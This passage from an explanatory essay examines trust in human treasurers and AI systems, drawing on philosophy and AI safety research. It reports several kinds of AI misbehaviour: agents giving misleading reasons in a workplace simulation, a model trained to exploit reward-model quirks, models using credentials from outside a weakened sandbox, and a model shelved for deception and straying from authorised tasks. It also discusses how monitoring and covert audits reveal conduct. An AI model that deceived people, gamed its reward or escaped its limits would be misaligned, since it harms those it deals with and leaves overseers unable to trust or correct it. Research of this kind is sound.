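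In Engeler and Raihani's data, helpers and punishers who had checked the cost returned almost the same share of the money (43.5 and 43.8 per cent), but observers sent the helpers 60.6 per cent and the punishers only 51.5. Observers may have held back money because they disliked the thought that a punisher was acting out of spite, or they may have wrongly expected punishers to return less. The figures come from separate experiments and can't distinguish these explanations, but they do show that observers' suspicions can go beyond anything in the conduct they are trying to predict.

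### What monitoring hides

People seem to know that good conduct is less informative when it has an audience. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014), participants first divided some money between themselves and another person, and later played a trust game. Only some knew from the start that their division might affect whether others trusted them. A generous division won more trust if the person had made it without knowing this, and if observers could be sure that it was genuine. Participants who had been stingy tended to lie about it when they could, and then proved untrustworthy.

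Monitoring gives an agent a reason to look trustworthy in everything she does. If an audit is certain to expose theft, it protects the money because even an uncommitted treasurer won't steal. The members then can't tell from her conduct whether she is committed. They can still tell whether she can do the accounts.

Stopping the audits would be much more informative. Suppose an opportunist would steal in any unaudited month with probability 0.5. Three clean months would raise the probability that Eva is committed from 0.7 to about 0.95, as much as the 20 good acts did on the more hopeful assumption. But there would be a 26 per cent chance that she would rob the club during those months, which is the risk the audits were meant to prevent.

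Auditing random months would cost less than auditing every month but wouldn't solve the problem, because if Eva doesn't know which months the auditor will choose, fear of being caught may keep her honest in all of them. To learn how she behaves unmonitored, the members need her to believe that nobody is checking. They could let her think she has sole control of the reserve fund while the bank quietly blocks any large withdrawal. This would protect the money and expose an opportunist who tried to take it. But if she suspects a trap, her restraint proves very little. The same problem arises with AI models that suspect they are being tested. And if she is honest and finds out, she may reasonably conclude that the members never trusted her.

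Whether the evidence is worth this trouble depends on whether the members hope to give their treasurer more freedom one day. If they do, they need to know how she would act without audits, and auditing everything delays finding out. If they can cheaply audit everything indefinitely, they have little practical need to know. Close monitoring also disadvantages honest treasurers, because it denies them the chance to show that they didn't need it.

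## What can be trusted in an AI system, and how it is tested

Suppose a club has an AI system keep its books, pay its bills and chase late subscriptions, with access to the reserve fund. The members still want to know whether it is fitting to trust the system, what it will do and what they can find out about it. It isn't clear that the system has any motives. But its developer can study it in ways that nobody could study Carl, by exposing thousands of copies to the same temptation or by inspecting the computations behind its answers.

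### Whether AI calls for trust or only reliance

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. Ryan was objecting to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to trust the technology itself as well as the people behind it. He accepts that people can have confidence in AI, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does, which are three of the conditions for trust. But he thinks AI can't betray anyone and doesn't have the right kind of motive. If trust requires goodwill, a machine that feels nothing can't be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. If trust instead depends on what the trustee ought to do, the trustee must be answerable for failing, and Ryan thinks a machine can't be. He regards any account that requires neither goodwill nor answerability as an account of reliance.

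One of Ryan's examples comes from Herman Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani has to get his wife to hospital and tells the robot to drive through a red light. The robot refuses, because its job is to protect its passengers. Tavani feels let down, but he admits it would be unfair to call this a betrayal when the robot couldn't have done otherwise. The example shows less than Ryan needs, because a human chauffeur who refused to jump the light wouldn't have betrayed Tavani either.

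Ryan also worries that calling machines trustworthy lets their makers escape blame. If a software fault makes a self-driving car crash, he thinks the manufacturer should be held responsible, even if nobody there could have foreseen the car's decision. This is a good reason to hold companies responsible, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can trust the machine, just as a dishonest treasurer is no less guilty because the committee that carelessly appointed him deserves some blame.

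Ryan wrote about narrow AI, which does specific tasks, and set more general systems aside as speculative. The leading systems of 2026 carry out long and varied tasks on people's behalf, often with the kind of discretion that Baier thought called for goodwill. That makes the question of trust more pressing, but a wider range of abilities doesn't give these systems the feelings that Ryan thought AI lacked.

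People seem to judge machines partly on moral grounds. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite research on trust in AI generally and in 20 particular systems, in which people's trust depended on how ethical and sincere they thought a system was, as well as on how well they thought it worked. Myers and Everett warn that people may also assume a clever system is morally good. More capable models tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but largely because developers have worked hard to train them that way. A member who sees that the system is good at arithmetic therefore learns very little about what it would do with the reserve fund.

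### Obligations without a mind

Simion and Kelp try to explain how a machine could be trustworthy without feelings or a character. They think of trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that an AI system's obligations come from its functions. A thing's design function is what its designer meant it to do. Its etiological function is what earlier things of its kind did that benefited people, where that benefit helps explain why the kind still exists. Hearts have an etiological function even though they have no designer. They exist because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive, so a heart that pumps badly is malfunctioning.

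A system's design function and its etiological function can conflict. Simion and Kelp imagine a system for diagnosing cancer whose design makes it crash whenever it meets an ordinary tumour. It works as designed, but it isn't trustworthy, because people keep making such systems in order to find tumours. When the two functions conflict, the etiological function takes priority. Simion and Kelp think Hawley's account has trouble with this case if a machine's commitments come from its design. Hawley also allows people to be trustworthy by making few commitments, but a self-driving car that never commits to taking anyone anywhere is hardly trustworthy.

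Their account also helps explain the lists of qualities, such as safety and explainability, that governments and companies expect of trustworthy AI. Under it, a quality belongs on the list only if the system needs it to do its job. A system that scores loan applications should explain its refusals, because applicants need to know how to improve their chances. A diagnostic system may not have to explain itself to patients, because few of them would follow the explanation.

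Choi (2023), in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, doubts that functions create obligations. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a woman with a mind set on navigating vehicles, and she survives because she is good at it. Navigating seems to be her function both by design and because it keeps her alive, but she has no obligation to do it, so it is unclear why a satnav should have one. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that a function only determines how a thing should work in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs breaks no obligation. This clarifies their claim but doesn't explain why the woman may give up navigating. They could say that her own interests outweigh her maker's purposes and that a satnav has no interests, but then a satnav's "obligation" would amount to much less than a person's.

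Choi also thinks a device that helps people without being obliged to is at least as trustworthy as one that only does its duty. Kelp and Simion respond with an example of two nurseries that have identical records, except that one gives the children a sticker every Friday. Parents might prefer the nursery with stickers, they argue, but have no reason to trust it more. This seems right about stickers, but it is less clear for a treasurer who points out errors she had no duty to look for.

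Another objection, from Fei Song, is that machines could betray people on Simion and Kelp's account. Kelp and Simion aren't sure that this is absurd. Like Hawley, they link betrayal to what people are entitled to expect of someone, and since AI systems are subject to norms, people can expect things *of* them. But by the same reasoning a heart could betray its owner by stopping, so being entitled to expect something doesn't seem to be enough for betrayal.

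Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, thinks trustworthy AI requires reliable technology and trustworthy people around it, and she looks for goodwill in those people. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some group unjustly even if every machine in it is reliable and every person means well. The objection shows that Song's conditions aren't sufficient, but a club would still be wise to check both the software and the firm that sells it.

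The function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching, and it has promoted conspiracy theories in the process. Carter objects that Simion and Kelp's account seems to imply that the system is highly trustworthy, because it does its job so well. They reply that it is trustworthy only about keeping people watching, and they compare it to a trustworthy gang member, who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders. They accept that moral norms apply to people's use of the system, but not that those norms affect how trustworthy it is.

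The reply is consistent, but it leaves out whether the system's function serves the people relying on it, which is what most of them want to know. A gang member's trustworthiness to his boss gives his victims no reason to trust him, and viewers need to know whether the system's function serves them or the company. Similarly, if the club's bookkeeping system stays on the market mainly because treasurers enjoy its cheerful reports, then producing those reports is arguably its etiological function, and it could perform that function reliably while the club ran out of money.

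### What honesty would require of a machine

In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) reach a conclusion closer to Ryan's by asking what makes an act honest. They define an act as honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. Objective reasons are those a fully informed adviser would mention, whether or not the person knows about them.

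By this definition, honesty requires more than saying what one believes. When pursuers who didn't recognise St Athanasius asked him where Athanasius was, he is supposed to have answered "Not far away". He believed what he said, but he wasn't cooperating with their search. In another example, Melanie is helpful and truthful to her victim so that she can later steal all the victim's money. Each kind act would normally be a reason to trust her, but is a reason for distrust when it is part of this plan. The victim sees only the kind acts, so she can't tell from them whether Melanie's conduct is honest in this sense.

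Nejati-Mehr and colleagues link honesty to trust, not reliance, so they think the word applies only to things it makes sense to treat as persons. This is a problem for Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' proposal for safe AI, a "Scientist AI" that makes honest predictions but isn't an agent. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that one part of a safety argument can't depend on the system being honest if another depends on it not being an agent. They suggest that Bengio call the system reliable instead, as one would a calculator. His proposal would lose little by the change, since its users mainly need accurate predictions.

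Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes Claude much more like a person, so Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think honesty can apply to it. They don't say whether Claude is a person. They also doubt that a tool can have the kind of obligations that would make it trustworthy, but they accept that if Simion and Kelp are right that it can, tools could be honest too.

Even if a system can be honest, it may be unclear what honesty requires in its role. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that would hurt her client isn't being dishonest as a lawyer, but the same silence might be dishonest between friends. AI systems have no settled role, since people use the same model as a research assistant, a legal adviser and a friend, sometimes in one conversation. If a member of a club asks its AI system whether the club can afford a new roof, he may want a treasurer's cautious estimate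 or help with a speech in favour of the roof, and an answer that is honest in one role could mislead him in the other.

### Whether a model means what it does

Researchers who test AI systems often describe their findings with words such as "scheming", which implies that a system covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They think the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they urge researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

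Researchers who studied sign language in apes had real behaviour to explain. A chimpanzee called Nim learned more than a hundred signs and often produced several in a row, which looked like sentences. Herbert Terrace, who led the project, later studied the videotapes and concluded that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made. Researchers can easily make a similar error with AI. If they call a false statement "deception" and then treat it as evidence that the model intended to deceive, they have assumed the intention by choosing that word.

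But sometimes an intention is the best available explanation. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that if beliefs and goals explain a system's behaviour well, that is evidence that the system really has them, just as the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence that gravity exists. This claim is stronger than Dennett's view that having beliefs and goals amounts to being predictable from the intentional stance.

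List considers the objection that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only continue a text in a statistically likely way. He draws on Levinstein and Herrmann, who point out that an accurate picture of the world can help a system predict text. Training a system only to predict text could therefore give it internal states that function as beliefs. List also rejects the argument that a system can't have goals because it is just running an algorithm. A person's brain is just cells exchanging signals, but it can still be true that she raised her arm in order to vote yes.

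He says that an intention causes an act if the person wouldn't have acted without it, and would also have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. This suggests a way to test the use of mental terms. Suppose the club's system keeps paying bills late. If it does so to make the bank balance look healthy in the annual report, it should pay on time once the report is out. If the members fix the payment dates, it should find another way to keep the balance high. If it is misreading the due dates, it should do neither. Summerfield and colleagues' warning applies most clearly to researchers who have seen the late payments but haven't checked what happens when the circumstances change.

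Others try to measure goal-directed behaviour without deciding whether a mind lies behind it. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (acting without a prompt), commitment over time, and coherence. The average places the system on one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer supervision. They estimate that a system that drafts contracts and revises them unprompted might average 3.0, the bottom of the second-highest level, and suggest that a lawyer approve the important clauses.

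The average can hide important differences between systems. A system that scores 4 for volition and commitment, 3 for purpose and coherence, and only 1 for foresight averages 3.0, but it seems more dangerous than one that scores 3 on everything. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend restricting systems that are persistent but short-sighted, so they wouldn't rely on the average alone. A larger limitation is that the score measures how organised a system is in pursuing its goals, not what those goals are, so Anna and a skilled embezzler could get the same score. Chiappetta and Mahari also haven't validated the test yet.

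### Misleading reasons that nobody asked for

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) also leaves intention out of its definition of deception. A system deceives if it systematically tries to make someone believe something false, whatever is going on inside it. The paper's experiment shows how models behave when good qualities conflict.

In a simulated company, AI agents assign colleagues to projects on their users' behalf. Two users, Alice and Carol, have each told friends in private messages that they refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them, but the projects can go ahead only if one of them works with him. The agents can read their own users' messages and are told not to reveal or hint at anything private. Another agent chairs the discussion and presses everyone for reasons. Alice's agent therefore can't be honest, keep her secret and get her the project she wants all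 at once. It could still avoid deceiving anyone by refusing to explain or by giving way.

In the main experiment, 140 agents running on seven open-weight models represented Alice or Carol. Of the 135 that tried to keep their user away from Bob, 107 (79 per cent) gave misleading reasons, though nobody had told them to mislead anyone. Some made false claims about who was suited to which project or when people were free. Others presented a genuine but minor consideration as decisive.

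The agents' written reasoning often resembled Dan's attitude to his expenses. They acknowledged evidence against what they were about to say, then concluded that the statement wasn't false. Taraz and colleagues don't treat this reasoning as proof of intent, because what a model writes before answering doesn't always accurately describe how it reached the answer.

If trust rests on motives, Alice might be pleased with her agent, which behaves as if it were loyal to her. Her colleagues have less reason to be, because it serves her by misleading them. An AI agent's goodwill towards its user is a poor guarantee that it will treat the other people it deals with well.

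The experiment also shows why a description of a disposition should specify the circumstances in which it appears. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71 per cent of the agents disclosed the secret. With the ordinary instruction 29 per cent did, and with a strong and specific one only 1 per cent did. So a user told that these models are discreet would learn very little unless she also knew what instructions they had been given.

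These figures come from a situation designed to be hard, with most of the easy ways out removed. The two agents in each run also influenced each other, so the 107 cases aren't independent. The study shows that models can mislead people in an ordinary office task without being told to, but not how often they do so in real workplaces.

### Asking the model about itself

The simplest way to learn about a model's character is to ask it. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested how well the answers match what models do. They gave language models personality questionnaires like those psychologists give people, and then tasks that measured related behaviour, such as taking risks or agreeing with whatever the user thinks.

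Training models to follow instructions made their answers to personality questionnaires more stable, and traits that go together in people also tended to go together in those answers. But the answers didn't reliably predict what the models did in tasks. When researchers told a model to adopt a certain personality, its answers changed as intended, but its behaviour changed little or inconsistently.

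People's descriptions of themselves are weak evidence too, as the studies of guilt-proneness showed. But a language model has a particular reason to give good answers that don't match its behavior, because it has learned from human writing how agreeable people describe themselves. Narrower questions may work better, because a model's conduct, like the honesty of Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren, may be easier to predict within one kind of task. Its account of what it would do with an unpaid invoice may therefore predict its behavior better than its opinion of its own conscientiousness.

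### Looking for a hidden objective

Nobody can look inside a treasurer to tell love from a perfect imitation of it. With an AI model, researchers can record every calculation it makes, but it is hard to work out what the calculations mean.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, tested whether investigators could discover an aim that others had planted in a model. Developers often train a model using a second system, a reward model, that scores its answers. The team trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models favour, even when users wouldn't want it. They invented a list of quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, and trained the model on documents describing them. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of the quirks. It also began to exploit others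 that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired something more general than a set of separate habits.

Four teams who didn't know the model's objective had three days to find it. Three had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The successful teams questioned the model, searched its training data and used a technique that breaks its internal activity into parts that people can often label.

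Four teams is a small sample, and the three successful ones could both look inside the model and read its training data, so their success doesn't show how much looking inside contributed by itself. Reading the training data is more like reading a complete record of a treasurer's upbringing than like reading his mind. The teams also knew that there was something to find, and an aim that arose by accident might be less tidy than one that researchers had written down in advance. Still, the result is encouraging, because the three teams found in days what the fourth hadn't found through conversation alone.

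It also suggests that aims and dispositions are less separate in this research than in some of the philosophy. Knowing the hidden objective was useful because it explained many odd habits at once and helped investigators predict new ones, which they could not have done from a list of habits alone.

### What developers measure

Much of what developers report about a new model concerns its propensities, meaning how often it behaves in a certain way when it has the chance. In November 2026 Anthropic rated as low the risk that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, would behave unsafely in high-stakes situations. In one test, Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The table gives the results that Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

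| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A developer can get figures like these by putting a model in the same situation repeatedly and changing one detail at a time. The members could never do that with Ben, because he would remember the first attempt. But a new version of a model is in some ways a new trustee, so a long record with one model doesn't simply transfer to its successor. Someone who judged Mythos 5.2 by the conduct of Mythos 5 would have expected it to leave the sandbox about twelve times as often as it did, and a later version could just as well be worse than the one before it.

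A low rate can also mean many failures if a model is in constant use. If a model oversteps in 3.1 per cent of tempting situations, and the situations are independent, the chance that it oversteps at least once in 100 of them is 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent. Such situations should be much rarer in ordinary use, since the testers had weakened the sandbox on purpose. A customer would also need to know how often tempting situations arise to estimate how many incidents to expect.

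A perfect test record still leaves some doubt. A model that misbehaves once in 100 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 test runs without a fault. Sifakis (2026) says in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that the most safety-critical systems need failure rates of around one in 100 million hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years. Ten thousand copies running at once could finish in under four years, but they might all share a weakness that the tests never triggered.

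Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, so their conduct in tests is a less certain guide to how they behave elsewhere. Repeating the same test doesn't remove this doubt, just as auditing a patient opportunist for more months didn't remove the doubt about them.

Sifakis argues that behaviour isn't enough, and that a trustworthy agent must also understand the norms that apply to it and take them into account when it decides what to do. His argument has some force where a system meets situations that nobody has tested, as the child with the letter did when he found the mailbox sealed. But a developer would still need evidence from a model's behaviour or internal workings to check whether it uses its knowledge of norms properly.

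If tests show that a model is prone enough to misbehave, its developer has sufficient reason to withhold it without proving bad intent. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

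### Trust on the evidence people have

Anthropic has also published a long statement of the character it wants its models to have, Claude's constitution (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It wants Claude to be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent", which is close to Potter's view of trustworthiness. Anthropic hopes that Claude's care and honesty will go deeper than obedience to rules.

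But Anthropic doesn't want safety to depend on having succeeded in giving Claude good values. In its constitution, it asks Claude to give a very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even if Claude becomes convinced that its other values require otherwise. Anthropic presents the two aims as insurance for each other, since respect for oversight should limit the damage if training has given Claude bad values, and good values should limit it if training has failed to make Claude respect oversight. In the terms of the debate about trust, Anthropic wants Claude to have good motives and also a disposition to respect oversight that doesn't depend on them.

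One reason the constitution gives for this is that the people overseeing Claude don't have the same evidence Claude does. Claude might be confident, and even correct, that some action against their wishes would do good, but Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI that they can rightly trust anyway, given what they do know. This standard requires more of Claude than being trustworthy. Anna might have been right that lending the club's savings to a desperate member would turn out well, but the other members, who could see only that the money was gone, would have had good reason to stop trusting her. By this standard, she should leave the money where it is or ask them first.

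A system that follows the policy will sometimes hold back when acting would have been better. Accepting this makes most sense while people have no good way to tell a well-founded conviction from a mistaken one. If researchers become much better at checking a model's aims, overseers will be able to allow it more discretion, just as a club can give more freedom to a treasurer it knows well.
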